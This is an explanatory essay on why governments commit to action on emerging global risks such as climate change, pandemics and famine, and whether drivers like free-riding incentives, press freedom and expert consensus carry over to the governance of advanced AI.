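# What drives government responses to emerging global risks, and whether the same drivers apply to advanced AI

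## Global risks, government commitments and how their causes are studied

An emerging global risk is a possible harm to many countries that is developing slowly, is unlikely in any one year, or is too new to have a track record. Examples include climate change, a severe pandemic, a large asteroid impact, and the failure or misuse of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have made extensive commitments on some of these risks and almost none on others, and governments that face the same risk often respond differently. A commitment here means a public undertaking that outsiders can check, such as a law, a target, a budget, an agency or a treaty. Researchers in political science, economics and disaster studies study why governments make, keep or break commitments. They look for drivers, which are factors that make a response more or less likely. Much of the difficulty is in distinguishing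 drivers from predictors, which only correlate with the response.

The term "emerging global risk" overlaps with several others. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, by Rhodes and Kemp, defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly kill a tenth or more of the world's population, and an existential risk as one that could end humanity or permanently curtail its progress. *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, defines an "emerging critical risk" as a new threat, or a familiar one changing under new conditions, that is of great strategic importance to a nation. The definition of an emerging global risk is wider than that of a global catastrophic risk because it sets no minimum death toll, and narrower than that of an emerging critical risk because the harm must reach many countries.

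Slow-moving risks and low-probability risks pose different problems. Climate change and antimicrobial resistance, the growing ability of microbes to survive drugs that used to kill them, already do harm, but the harm grows gradually and no single year forces a decision. Severe pandemics and asteroid impacts are rare, so they do no harm in most years. If, for illustration, a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of striking in any year, the chance that it strikes is about 4 per cent within a four-year term of office and about 26 per cent within thirty years. A government that ignores the risk will probably leave office before the disaster happens, even though ignoring it for a generation is a serious gamble for the country. The difference also matters for research, because researchers can track a country's emissions every year but may be unable to see how good its pandemic planning is until a pandemic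 strikes.

### Five stages of response

Studies that appear to disagree about a driver of government action on a risk have sometimes measured different stages of the response. It helps to distinguish five stages.

| Stage | What the government does | Climate example | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Names the risk as a problem it has to deal with | A national risk assessment lists extreme heat | Risk registers, official reports |
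| Commitment | Gives a public undertaking | A net-zero target for 2050 | Number and ambition of pledges |
| Adopted policy | Puts rules, taxes or subsidies in force | A carbon tax | Counts and stringency of policies |
| Implementation | Spends, builds, enforces, rehearses | New wind farms, inspections | Spending, deployment, preparedness indices, maturity levels |
| Outcome | Reduces the harm or the exposure to it | Lower emissions | Change against what would have happened anyway |

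The categories overlap somewhat. A law that sets a target is a commitment, while a law that makes a power station pay for its carbon emissions is both a commitment and adopted policy.

Fewer countries reach each successive stage. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Global readiness for carbon neutrality*, tracked more than 190 countries through four stages similar to the last four above. By May 2024, 151 countries had a carbon-neutrality target, but only 72 had what the team judged a complete policy framework. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median country scored 65 for targets, 36 for policies, 25 for actions and 38 for effectiveness. A full mark for targets means alignment with global climate goals, while a full mark for policies or actions means parity with the most advanced countries, so the drop from 65 to 25 is less meaningful than it looks. A safer conclusion is that most countries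 are far behind the leaders in carrying out their carbon-neutrality commitments.

The United States shows how far a country's rank can shift between stages. Schaub, Tosun and Jordan (2024), in *Climate Action through Policy Expansion and/or Dismantling*, counted 375 American climate policies in 2023, more than for any other country. Germany had 204, and the median among European OECD members was 21. Yet Zhang and colleagues place the United States in the bottom half of the world for both the ambition of its targets and its effectiveness in cutting emissions, despite what they call comprehensive policy systems. This may be partly because 36 per cent of the 375 policies only provide information and 23 per cent are voluntary. DW reported in November 2025 that the country had slipped to 65th in the Climate Change Performance Index, a yearly ranking by environmental groups, but that rank is poor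 evidence of a gap between stages because it comes two years and a change of president after the policy count.

A country can also expand renewable energy quickly despite weak climate policy. In the index's 2027 edition, Türkiye ranks 24th on renewable energy but only 59th on climate policy, according to Bianet's *COP31'e ev sahipliği yapan Türkiye'ye "çok düşük" iklim notu*. Its solar capacity roughly tripled between 2022 and September 2026, but electricity from fossil fuels still rose from 186 to 201 terawatt-hours between 2022 and 2025.

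Counting pledges is easy but can mislead, because pledges are hard to compare. *Warming assessment of the bottom-up Paris Agreement emissions pledges* (Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen, 2018) compares them by estimating the warming that would follow by 2100 if every country matched the ambition of a given country's pledge. India's first pledge under the 2015 Paris Agreement corresponds to 2.6 °C, the European Union's to 3.2 °C, the United States' to 4 °C and China's to more than 5.1 °C. Any such figure depends on a rule for dividing the world's remaining emissions fairly. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,542 versions of that division and found that rich countries' targets look weak if the rule takes account of past emissions and ability to pay, but better under other principles.

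Policy counts depend on what the compiler counts as a policy. The database that Schaub and colleagues used includes strategy papers and roadmaps, and it lists 163 Chinese climate policies in place in 2023. In *Unpacking China's climate policy mixes*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) gathered 358 that the central government adopted between 2016 and 2022, and found that the number of policies and their intensity did not move together. Some researchers try to solve this by measuring stringency. For the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford Climate Policy Monitor 2025 Annual Review* (2025), more than 60 law firms collected hundreds of data points on each policy across 37 jurisdictions. In *Assessing climate ambition through policy outputs*, Ye (2025) combined the breadth and depth of policies in 35 large emitters from 1990 to 2020 into one measure, which rose after the Paris Agreement although actual policy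 performance did not. He calls this measure "ambition", but the warming studies use that word for pledges, so treating the two as the same would mean comparing different stages.

To measure implementation, researchers of pandemics and disasters often use preparedness indices, which score a country's plans, laboratories, stocks and staff before anything has happened. A related tool, the OECD's maturity model, divides the management of an emerging risk into seven steps: identifying the risk, assessing it and sharing the information, finding gaps in existing management, setting priorities, holding exercises, making flexible plans, and carrying out the recommendations. A country is rated at one of five levels on each step. At the "nascent" level, its practice is improvised and reactive. At "progressing", basic processes exist, and at "established", they are standard practice. At "leading", the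 government also measures its practice, and at "pioneering", it continuously improves it at the limit of what is possible.

The OECD applied the model to Ireland, Israel, Korea and the United States. Israel scored "leading" or better on most steps. Ireland recognises risks well but prepares for them poorly. It has two national risk assessments, systematic scanning for new threats and public consultation, but no regular exercises for emerging risks and no documented process for checking whether departments act on recommendations. The evidence consists of documents, a questionnaire and interviews with officials, who have some interest in making their country look good. The OECD itself describes the model as a starting point for analysis. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) takes a comparable approach to AI, counting how many of 24 countries have capabilities such as incident reporting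 and independent verification.

Even a well-governed state can struggle to implement its commitments. In *Bridging the Gap Between China's Climate Ambition and Action*, Liu and Cui (2025) describe China as having strong climate governance and ample finance. They attribute its shortfall in implementation to competing policy goals, limited institutional capacity, the concentration of technology, and weak data and communications.

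People ultimately care about outcomes, but these are the hardest thing to credit to a government. Emissions also fall in a recession, so the effect of policies has to be measured against what would have happened without them. Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and Wilson estimated that the climate policies they studied together lowered emissions in 2022 by 3.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is a real effect but much less than the Paris goals require. *Taking stock of national climate policies to evaluate implementation* put the gap in 2030 between existing policies and the Paris goals at 22.4 to 28.2 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, and found that full delivery of every pledge would close about a third of it. The other two thirds came from pledges that were too weak, so broken promises explain less than half of the shortfall.

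### Why neglect is the expected result

Protection against a global risk is close to what economists call a public good, because once it exists, countries that contributed nothing also benefit. If one state cuts its emissions or tightens the safety rules for its laboratories, most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. The state's own taxpayers and firms bear the cost immediately, while the benefit comes later, if at all, because the disaster might not have happened anyway or the measure might not work.

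A made-up example shows how these features multiply. Suppose a measure costs a country 10 today and has an even chance of bringing the whole world a benefit of 100 in thirty years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the expected benefit is worth 100 × 0.5 ÷ 1.03³⁰ today, or about 20.6. That is about twice the cost, so the measure is worthwhile for the world as a whole. But a country that receives 5 per cent of the benefit gets only about 1.03 for the 10 it spends. It would need nearly half of the world's benefit to recover its costs by acting alone. Every country can make the same calculation and leave the expense to others, which economists call free-riding.

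Domestic politics adds to the problem. Schaub and colleagues point out that climate regulation imposes direct, visible costs on particular groups, while its benefits are diffuse and uncertain. This invites opposition both when a government adopts the rules and when a successor considers dropping them. Voters may also give a government little credit for preventing a disaster. The University of Cambridge, presenting a report by its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued more broadly that political systems often give policymakers too little incentive to think about emerging or long-term issues, especially those involving vested interests and hard trade-offs.

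International rules broadly fit this reasoning. Rhodes and Kemp find clusters of dedicated regulation, often of doubtful effectiveness, for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, climate change and pandemics. They find more gaps than effective policy for asteroid impacts and catastrophic uses of AI. Governments do still make commitments, including 151 carbon-neutrality pledges. But a pledge costs little when it is announced and leaves most of the expense to later governments, so governments have an incentive to make generous promises and deliver little on them. The argument is weaker where a country keeps most of the benefit. National defence mainly protects the nation that pays for it, and the University of Cambridge noted that defence ministries often do have procedures for deciding about extreme risks.

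### Policymakers on catastrophic risk

In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) examine whether officials themselves see the problem this way. They interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020, for thirty to eighty minutes each. The interviewees worked for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations, the European Commission, civil society groups and companies, and all had roles in the governance of AI or biotechnology.

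Most of them thought existing arrangements were inadequate, regardless of the technology they worked on. In early 2020, a UN policy lead on health security said of pandemics that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Several expected governments to act only after a disaster. One senior adviser predicted in late 2019 that pandemic preparedness would follow the pattern of American homeland security, which the government took seriously only after the attacks of September 2001. Others described short-term incentives. An epidemiologist explained that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat each emergency as an unforeseeable exception. A former UN official said that staff at international bodies respond to member states' mandates, the daily news and competition with other agencies for budgets.

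This fits the economic account, but the interviews also revealed a kind of neglect that it leaves out, in which nobody has much reason to oppose action and the subject gets lost. Legislators have too little time for anything beyond the next item on their agenda. When a health ministry asks the treasury for money for "preparedness", budget officials have no standard definition of the word. One interviewee persuaded a senior congressional staffer, whose boss had no particular interest in the matter, to make a small wording change in a directive, which released a significant sum for research. Nathan and Hyams therefore distinguish obstacles that better language, routines and persistence could remove from those created by elections or by economic and military competition between states, where powerful people have a reason to resist any reform. Their interviewees placed much of their hope outside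 government, in professional standards, research funding and finance, and seldom mentioned new government institutions.

Nathan and Hyams found their sixteen interviewees through trusted contacts and referrals. This sample cannot represent policymakers in general, and they do not claim that it does. The interviews also record perceptions, and people who have spent their careers in policy are naturally inclined to believe that skilled individuals make a difference. The study has no comparison group of governments that acted early. It provides good evidence of which mechanisms are plausible but little evidence of how much each one matters.

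### Four kinds of evidence

To find out how much a driver matters, researchers mostly rely on four methods.

A cross-country regression uses data from many countries to estimate how a measure of the response varies with each of several possible drivers, holding the others constant. It allows broad comparison and quantifies each relationship. Its main weakness is confounding, where a factor that is missing from the model or badly measured may produce both the supposed driver and the response. The response may also influence the supposed driver. And the world has only about 200 countries, many of them with poor data. *Technocrats vs. tipping points*, a comparison of the politics behind national climate policies, covers 28 countries, and the earlier global analysis it builds on covers 99. Samples of that size cannot separate the effects of many factors that tend to occur together.

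A natural experiment uses an accident of timing or geography that exposes some places to a driver and spares others, for reasons unrelated to how they would have responded. For example, when election dates are fixed, a flood may hit one province a month before a vote and a similar province a month after. If the exposure is as good as random, the driver caused the difference in response. Such accidents are rare, however, and a result about flood relief in one country may not hold for a pandemic treaty.

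Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) assumes that causes work in combination. The researcher scores each case on a few conditions, say a free press, a recent disaster and a strong industry lobby, and looks for combinations shared by cases with the same outcome. QCA can show that a disaster mattered only where the press was free, a pattern that a standard regression may miss by averaging across cases. But the results can change if the researcher moves the cutoff between "free" and "not free". The possible combinations also soon outnumber the cases. Five yes-or-no conditions give 32 combinations, so in a study of 20 countries at least 12 combinations have no cases.

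A case study uses documents and interviews to trace one or a few decisions, and can establish who knew what, when they knew it and what they did about it. No other method shows a causal mechanism as closely. Case studies are less able to show what would have happened otherwise, or whether other countries would have acted the same way. The Global Governance Forum's *Putting Risk on the Agenda* contrasts Haiti, where governance has failed, with Barbados, which has strong rule of law and effective institutions. But the two countries also differ in history, wealth and size, and comparing only one pair cannot show which difference explains their different outcomes.

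### A worked example of confounding

An example with invented numbers illustrates confounding. Suppose that across a set of countries, press freedom correlates 0.5 with commitment to tackling some risk. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, and political scientists would consider 0.5 a strong result. Suppose also that national income correlates 0.6 with both press freedom and commitment. Richer countries tend to have freer newspapers, and they can more easily afford climate ministries and vaccine stocks.

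Income alone would then produce a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 between press freedom and commitment, even if journalists had no influence whatever. The partial correlation, which is what remains after allowing for income, is

(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6) ÷ √[(1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.6²)] = 0.14 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.22.

Before the adjustment for income, press freedom was associated with 25 per cent of the variation in commitment (0.5 squared). Afterwards, it was associated with about 5 per cent of the remaining variation. With 50 countries, chance alone would produce a partial correlation at least this far from zero about one time in eight, so a researcher could no longer rule out that press freedom and commitment are unrelated once income is taken into account.

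The remaining 0.22 cannot yet be attributed to press freedom, because state capacity, meaning a government's ability to design, fund and enforce policy, could account for it as income accounted for the rest. Adjusting for income can also remove too much. If a free press makes a country richer, say by exposing corruption, and the wealth then makes commitments affordable, part of what the calculation subtracted was an effect of press freedom. The arithmetic is the same whether or not this happens, so only outside knowledge of how press freedom and income influence each other can settle the question.

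Published comparisons often don't test what causes the differences they find. *Putting Risk on the Agenda* reports that closed autocracies face nearly double the catastrophic risk of liberal democracies, then recommends a free press and stronger accountability without such a test. The recommendation may well be right, but a difference between types of regime cannot show that the press is the reason for it.

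## When findings about other risks can be applied to AI

Researchers know far more about how governments responded to climate change, ozone depletion and pandemics than about how they respond to advanced AI. Many claims about AI policy therefore rest on transfer, which means applying a finding about one risk to another. Written out in full, the argument for a transfer has four premises and a conclusion:

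1. A factor caused governments to respond to an earlier risk.
2. It did so through a known mechanism.
3. The mechanism works only under certain conditions.
4. AI meets those conditions.
5. Therefore the factor should make governments more likely to respond to AI.

### How the argument can fail

A factor linked to the earlier response may not have caused it. In the invented example above, if national income fully explained the link between press freedom and commitment, press freedom might still help predict which countries regulate AI, but making the press freer would not make a country more likely to do so.

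The factor may also be a real cause, but nobody has identified how it works. Suppose a free press did lead governments to act on climate change. Journalists may have done this by showing voters the damage from floods, or by exposing officials who missed their own targets. With AI, journalists can show damage only once some has happened, and they can expose missed targets only where a government has set some. A researcher who knows only that the press mattered cannot tell which of these conditions to look for.

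The conditions a finding depends on are easy to overlook because they were present throughout the original study. A struck match lights only if there is oxygen, for example, but people who have always been surrounded by oxygen may not think to mention it. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls such conditions support factors. Even with a complete list of them, researchers would have to check whether AI meets each one, and the answer may differ between kinds of AI or change within a few years.

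*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives a formal treatment of when a study's result holds outside its original setting. An effect is "transportable" if researchers can use experiments on one population and observation of another to work out how likely an outcome would be in the second population if somebody deliberately set a variable to a given value. This can differ from how likely the outcome is where the variable merely happens to have that value. To decide whether an effect is transportable, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of which variables influence which, and mark every point at which the two populations may differ. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) tests whether what the populations have in common overrides their differences.

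To illustrate such a calculation with invented numbers, suppose that a disaster raises the chance of a new law by 60 percentage points where experts agree on its cause, and by 10 points where they disagree. If experts agreed about 80 per cent of past disasters, the average effect was 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 points. If they would agree about only 20 per cent of AI disasters, the expected effect is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 points. Applying the past average to AI would therefore overstate the effect by 30 points. But the 20-point estimate is right only if the 60- and 10-point effects also hold for AI. If AI companies can block laws that other industries could not, those effects are wrong too, and adjusting the proportions will not correct the estimate.

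Pearl and Bareinboim complain that most writing on external validity lists threats, or things that might go wrong, and rarely states the assumptions that would justify a transfer. They say that listing threats looks prudent, whereas stating an assumption invites criticism. Much of the debate about AI analogies has the same weakness. Differences between AI and uranium are easy to name, but they matter only if they affect how the driver produces the response. For example, the fact that computer chips are not radioactive matters a great deal to an inspector looking for them, but it has little bearing on whether an election makes ministers more cautious.

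This theory starts from experiments, but nearly all studies of governments are observational. The original effect is therefore uncertain, as well as whether it applies to AI.

### Four questions for each driver

The word "should" in the conclusion conceals two further assumptions. One is that nothing about AI pushes harder in the opposite direction. The other is that "respond" means the same thing for both risks. Adding these to the premises gives four questions to ask of any proposed driver:

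1. Is the mechanism known?
2. Are its conditions present for AI?
3. Does AI add an opposing force?
4. Is the response being measured the same kind of response?

A factor can affect one stage of a government's response to a risk without affecting another. Evidence that a factor led governments to set climate targets would support a prediction about whether they will adopt national AI strategies, but not about whether they will inspect AI companies.

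If the answer is no, a driver may still work for AI, but the earlier evidence gives little reason to expect that, and a claim about AI needs its own evidence.

### What sets AI apart

*Advanced AI Governance*, a research review from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term "strategic parameters" for the features of the world that largely determine which ways of governing AI are workable. For the four questions, five of these parameters are relevant: how fast AI changes, who develops it, who knows about it, what people hope to gain from it, and how much experts disagree about the worst outcomes.

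A few firms, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems, which *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) describes as the few trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. This concentration makes action easier in one respect than on climate change, where almost every country has emissions to cut. But most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, so they can respond mainly by regulating how people use AI or by diplomacy. A cross-country study of their choices would be little help in predicting what the US or Chinese government will do. The concentration may also be temporary. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the ability to develop AI spreads quickly to smaller actors whose work the state can't easily observe.

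Private companies hold much of the relevant knowledge about AI, whereas public bodies measure and publish temperatures, and governments held the secrets of the early nuclear age. Just Security's *The tragedy of AI governance* describes power shifting from public to private hands in fundamental research and data as well as products. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and give outside auditors access from the start of a model's development. They criticise arrangements in which companies merely report the results of voluntary or loosely specified tests shortly before release. Any driver that works by informing officials or the public therefore depends partly on what firms choose to disclose.

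The expected benefits of AI are large but disputed, and they can create opposition to regulation well before anyone receives them. Chatham House, a British think tank, cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will eventually affect almost 40 per cent of jobs, and a conservative estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that it will raise productivity by around 0.5 per cent over ten years. The two figures measure different things, but governments will differ greatly on how much they would lose by restraining AI, depending on which figure they give weight to. Chatham House reports that states disagree radically about how strategically important AI will be. AI also has military uses, and Just Security points out that most states are wary of strict regulation because it might drive innovation elsewhere.

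Expert disagreement about AI's worst outcomes is hard to compare with disagreement about climate change. Bengio and colleagues, who take extreme risks from AI seriously, acknowledge that experts don't agree on how exactly such risks arise or how to manage them. Climate scientists argue over how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause, but they agree on the mechanism and have a long record of measurements. A driver of government action that depends on expert agreement may therefore be weaker for AI, unless new evidence brings the experts together.

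### The pace of AI and the pace of lawmaking

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021. The law entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal. Many of the obligations for high-risk uses of AI apply later still.

Bengio and colleagues reported in 2024 that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, while chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient each year. If those rates had held from the Act's proposal to the start of the general-purpose rules, investment in a leading model would have grown about a hundredfold. With better chips and algorithms included, the effective input to training would have grown 10.5 times a year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5), or about 20,000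 times over the whole period. This calculation assumes that the rates stayed constant for four years, and a system's capability and danger do not grow in proportion to the input.

AI can change much more than climate change does while a law is being passed. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rises by well under 1 per cent a year, so a climate law that takes four years to pass still addresses nearly the same problem it was drafted for. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, by contrast, contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, and interest in the subject rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The rules began to apply less than three years after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that a legislature can respond fairly quickly if a suitable bill is already under discussion.

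Bengio and colleagues propose policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows, so that governments depend less on passing new laws. They note that it took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and warn that for AI "decades could be too long".

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites a distinction between decisive and accumulative risks from AI. A decisive risk is the risk of a sudden catastrophe, such as losing control of a very capable system. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms, for example to public trust, security and institutions, that together weaken a society. Only accumulative risks resemble climate change, so findings about slow-moving risks do not automatically apply to advanced AI as a whole.

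A faster risk may be easier to govern in some respects. Ojanen (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Governance Problems*, compares climate change and AI on eight attributes, including scientific certainty, accountability and cost. He concludes that climate change might be the more challenging long-term problem because it sets present and future generations against each other more clearly. The earlier cost-benefit example partly supports this conclusion. In that example, a country's own share of a benefit thirty years away was worth about a tenth of what the country paid. If the benefit came after five years, the share would be worth about a fifth, which doubles the incentive but leaves it far below the cost.

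### Lessons from earlier technologies

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy parts of their governance, and because they differ from each other. He rated four characteristics as follows.

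| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The ratings for genetic engineering describe the 1970s, and Vermeer cautions that the technology and its threats have changed since.

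AI does not fit neatly into any of the columns. Developing a frontier model takes scarce expertise and equipment, as a nuclear weapon does, but the finished product is a file that people can copy, like encryption software. The difference matters because, according to Vermeer, successful controls have concentrated on physical things. President Kennedy feared in the 1960s that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade, yet only ten have ever had them. Efforts to stop their spread focused on nuclear material, weapons tests and delivery systems, all of which inspectors can look for. The American government had much less success with encryption. It classed encryption as a munition and controlled its export, but determined foreign users obtained strong encryption anyway. The weakened versions that companies made for export left security flaws, some of which researchers were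 still finding in 2023.

Two of Vermeer's cases changed over time while the technology stayed roughly the same, which makes them more informative than the comparison between technologies. In 1979 American security officials and academics began talks that led to agreement on limited government review of encryption research. That agreement collapsed once banks, hospitals and online shops needed encryption, and most export restrictions ended within a few years of a critical 1996 report by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. Genetic engineering followed a similar course. In the 1970s a fairly small group of scientists suspended certain experiments and, at the 1975 Asilomar conference, agreed on safety rules for resuming them. When the gene-editing tool CRISPR made heritable changes to human embryos feasible, more people had a stake in the outcome, commercial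 interests were larger and the dispute was partly ethical. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, in breach of his country's regulations, and leading scientists disagreed about whether to call for another moratorium.

In both histories, agreement weakened as more parties and more money became involved. This is consistent with commercial stakes working against agreement, although other things changed too. AI already involves many parties and a great deal of money. Vermeer notes that the pause on AI development proposed in a 2023 open letter quickly failed, and that many who signed the letter ignored the pause.

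He concludes that if AI poses serious risks, requires large resources and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) might help. If the risks prove minimal, governments could leave most of the work to private standard-setters, as they did with the internet. If dangerous AI becomes cheap to develop, the encryption case is a warning against rules that set national security against commerce, and shared professional norms like those of Asilomar may be more useful. More than one of these conditions may hold at once, for example if training a frontier model stays expensive but copying one is cheap.

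Vermeer's study is only indirect evidence of what drives governments, because it mostly covers which controls worked after they were adopted. Governments may fail to adopt effective controls or may adopt ineffective ones.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use the nuclear precedent and found the same mixture of purposes. Some propose an "IAEA for AI", which requires the two technologies to be alike in the relevant ways. Others use nuclear history in ways that do not require close similarity, such as borrowing concepts, learning from failures or showing that governments once took radical proposals seriously. Hatz argues that critics who list differences between AI and nuclear weapons overlook these purposes. She is right that an analogy can supply good ideas without being close. But a claim that some factor will cause governments to act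 needs stronger evidence, and Hatz cites earlier warnings that nuclear history is a single case from which we cannot tell what would have happened otherwise.

The reasoning behind nuclear controls on scarce inputs also applies to AI chips, but the reliability of nuclear inspections does not carry over. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control advanced chips more easily than data or algorithms, because chips are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. They also accept that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the nuclear case has no equivalent to the release of a trained model.

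### The climate analogy

Climate policy is the most studied government response to a global risk, but people disagree about how much it can teach AI policymakers. Josephine Schwab's Effective Altruism Forum post *What AI governance can learn from climate* argues that people working on AI ignore three decades of experience with systemic risk, precaution and decisions that are difficult to reverse. A reader who works on climate replied that many of the parallels were true but gave AI policymakers little to act on, and that they seemed mainly to show how hard it is to act wisely on fast-moving, politicised problems.

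Schwab conceded that her article mainly diagnoses the problem, but she offered three recommendations. The first is to make specific capability thresholds legally binding conditions for releasing a model. She argues that the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals worked because it gave policymakers measurable indicators. However, instruments can measure ozone directly, while tests of an AI system can sometimes reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, as Bengio and colleagues point out. The second recommendation is to penalize countries that leave an AI treaty, much as the Montreal Protocol used trade measures against countries outside it. The principle is sound, but it is hard to apply to the United States or China, because the other members would want access to their markets and technology. The third, to work through the political contacts that climate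 groups have built, depends least on AI resembling climate change, but she gives no evidence that this would be faster than building new contacts.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to three conditions: clear scientific consensus, available substitutes for the harmful products, and financial arrangements that made joining attractive to poorer countries. Governments could create similar financial arrangements for AI. But there is no scientific consensus on the worst risks, and so far no substitute offers the same commercial and military advantages as frontier AI with less danger. The ozone case is therefore useful for designing an AI treaty, but it is weak evidence that governments will sign one.

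Policy tools borrowed from other risks need the same scrutiny as findings about those risks. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes tradable permits for the computing power used in frontier AI, enforced by random audits and rising penalties. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whenever someone emits it, but a unit of computing power produces more capability every year. A permit for a fixed amount of computing would allow about six times as much effective training after two years at the rate of algorithmic progress that Bengio and colleagues give, so a regulator would have to keep tightening the limit to hold the risk steady.

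A more pessimistic blog post, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), argues that most global coordination problems get easier with time, but that coordinating on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities across most tasks, does not. Once overfishing or warming has done enough visible damage, countries can see that cooperation is worthwhile. With AGI, the post argues, the damage may not be visible in time, countries may not get repeated chances to cooperate, and the prize for reaching it first is unusually large. The argument is strong for a sudden loss of control but weaker for harms that build up gradually, because governments could learn from those. The post may also overstate how much time helps climate policy, since decades of increasingly visible damage have not closed the gap between pledges and the Paris goals.

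Comparing government responses to climate change and AI can also mislead. The Ethics Centre, an Australian non-profit, contrasts four decades of climate institutions, including the Paris Agreement and mandatory corporate disclosure, with a handful of underfunded AI safety institutes. The imbalance is real, but most governments became concerned about advanced AI only recently. A fairer comparison would be between today's AI policy and climate policy when it was similarly new, and would compare laws with laws and spending with spending.

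## Press freedom and news coverage

Press freedom is the ability of journalists to gather and publish information without state control or reprisal. Researchers usually measure it with a country index, such as the annual index from Reporters Without Borders, a group that defends journalists. The group's definition also covers economic and social interference, according to *Most science is published from countries lacking in democracy*, so a newspaper that drops a story to please an advertiser is less free even if the state leaves it alone. Scores now run from 0 to 100, where 85 or more is good and less than 40 is very serious. The group changed its method in 2022, so older scores are hard to compare with newer ones. In the 2020 edition, which *Anti-clustering in the national SARS-CoV-2 daily infection counts* compares with countries' COVID-19 statistics, 0 was the best score and 100 the worst.

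Press freedom differs from press reach, which is the number of people who read, watch or hear the news, and from the amount of coverage a particular risk receives. A free newspaper may have few readers, and even a popular one may hardly mention asteroid impacts. Press freedom also differs from democracy, although measures of the two overlap. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, for example, covers civil liberties as well as elections and the functioning of government. These distinctions matter because the two strongest studies of how news affects governments measured reach and coverage. Both concern countries with a relatively free press, so neither tested what happens when a government gains or loses control of its newspapers.

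### How news could lead a government to act

News can inform the government itself. Local officials who expect punishment for a bad harvest have a reason to hide it, and ministers may learn the truth from a newspaper. A free press may also improve official figures. *Anti-clustering* assumes that officials are under more pressure to publish honest data where the press is freer, and uses the press freedom index to check whether suspiciously smooth COVID-19 counts might result from manipulation.

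News can also inform voters, who then reward politicians for dealing with a problem or remove them for neglecting it. Finally, officials who fear being blamed may correct a failure before journalists expose it, so a study that only counts articles will miss this effect.

Each mechanism depends on different political conditions. Informing officials could work in a dictatorship that tolerates some reporting. Informing voters works only if elections are competitive enough for votes to matter. Fear of blame works only if someone can punish the official, such as a voter, a judge, a party superior or a foreign donor.

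### Sen on famine

The best-known claim about the press and disasters is the economist Amartya Sen's observation, in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), that no independent and democratic country with a relatively free press had ever had a substantial famine. His main example is China, where nearly 30 million people died in the famine of 1958 to 1961 while the government kept the policies responsible in place for three years. China had no free press, no opposition parties in parliament and no multiparty elections. India had famines under British rule until 1943 but none after independence in 1947, despite droughts and crop failures.

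The claim rests on Sen's argument that famine victims are people too poor to buy food, so a government can save them by restoring their incomes, for instance through public employment. In the Bengal famine of 1943, food production had not fallen, but prices had soared and farm wages had not kept up. If famine is cheap to prevent and the remedy is well known, a government that lets one happen has no excuse, and a few newspaper reports can do it great political damage.

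India became a multiparty democracy and kept a free press at the same time, so its history cannot show how much the press contributed on its own. It is also unclear how much press freedom the mechanism requires. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) argued that Zimbabwean newspapers would still have reported a famine, whereas Burmese ones would not. The Zimbabwean authorities harassed and censored journalists but did not control every newspaper. If the argument is right, a press with a poor score on a press freedom index may be free enough to prevent a famine, and improving the score may make little difference.

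Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, challenges the claim with the case of Bihar, an Indian state that suffered severe food shortages in 1966 and 1967. He also objects that the argument relies partly on assumptions about what motivates people, not only on the historical record. A defender of the claim could argue that Bihar's famine was not "substantial", since people can disagree about how many deaths that word requires. The contrast between India and China is too large to depend on that definition, but the claim that there are no exceptions is less secure.

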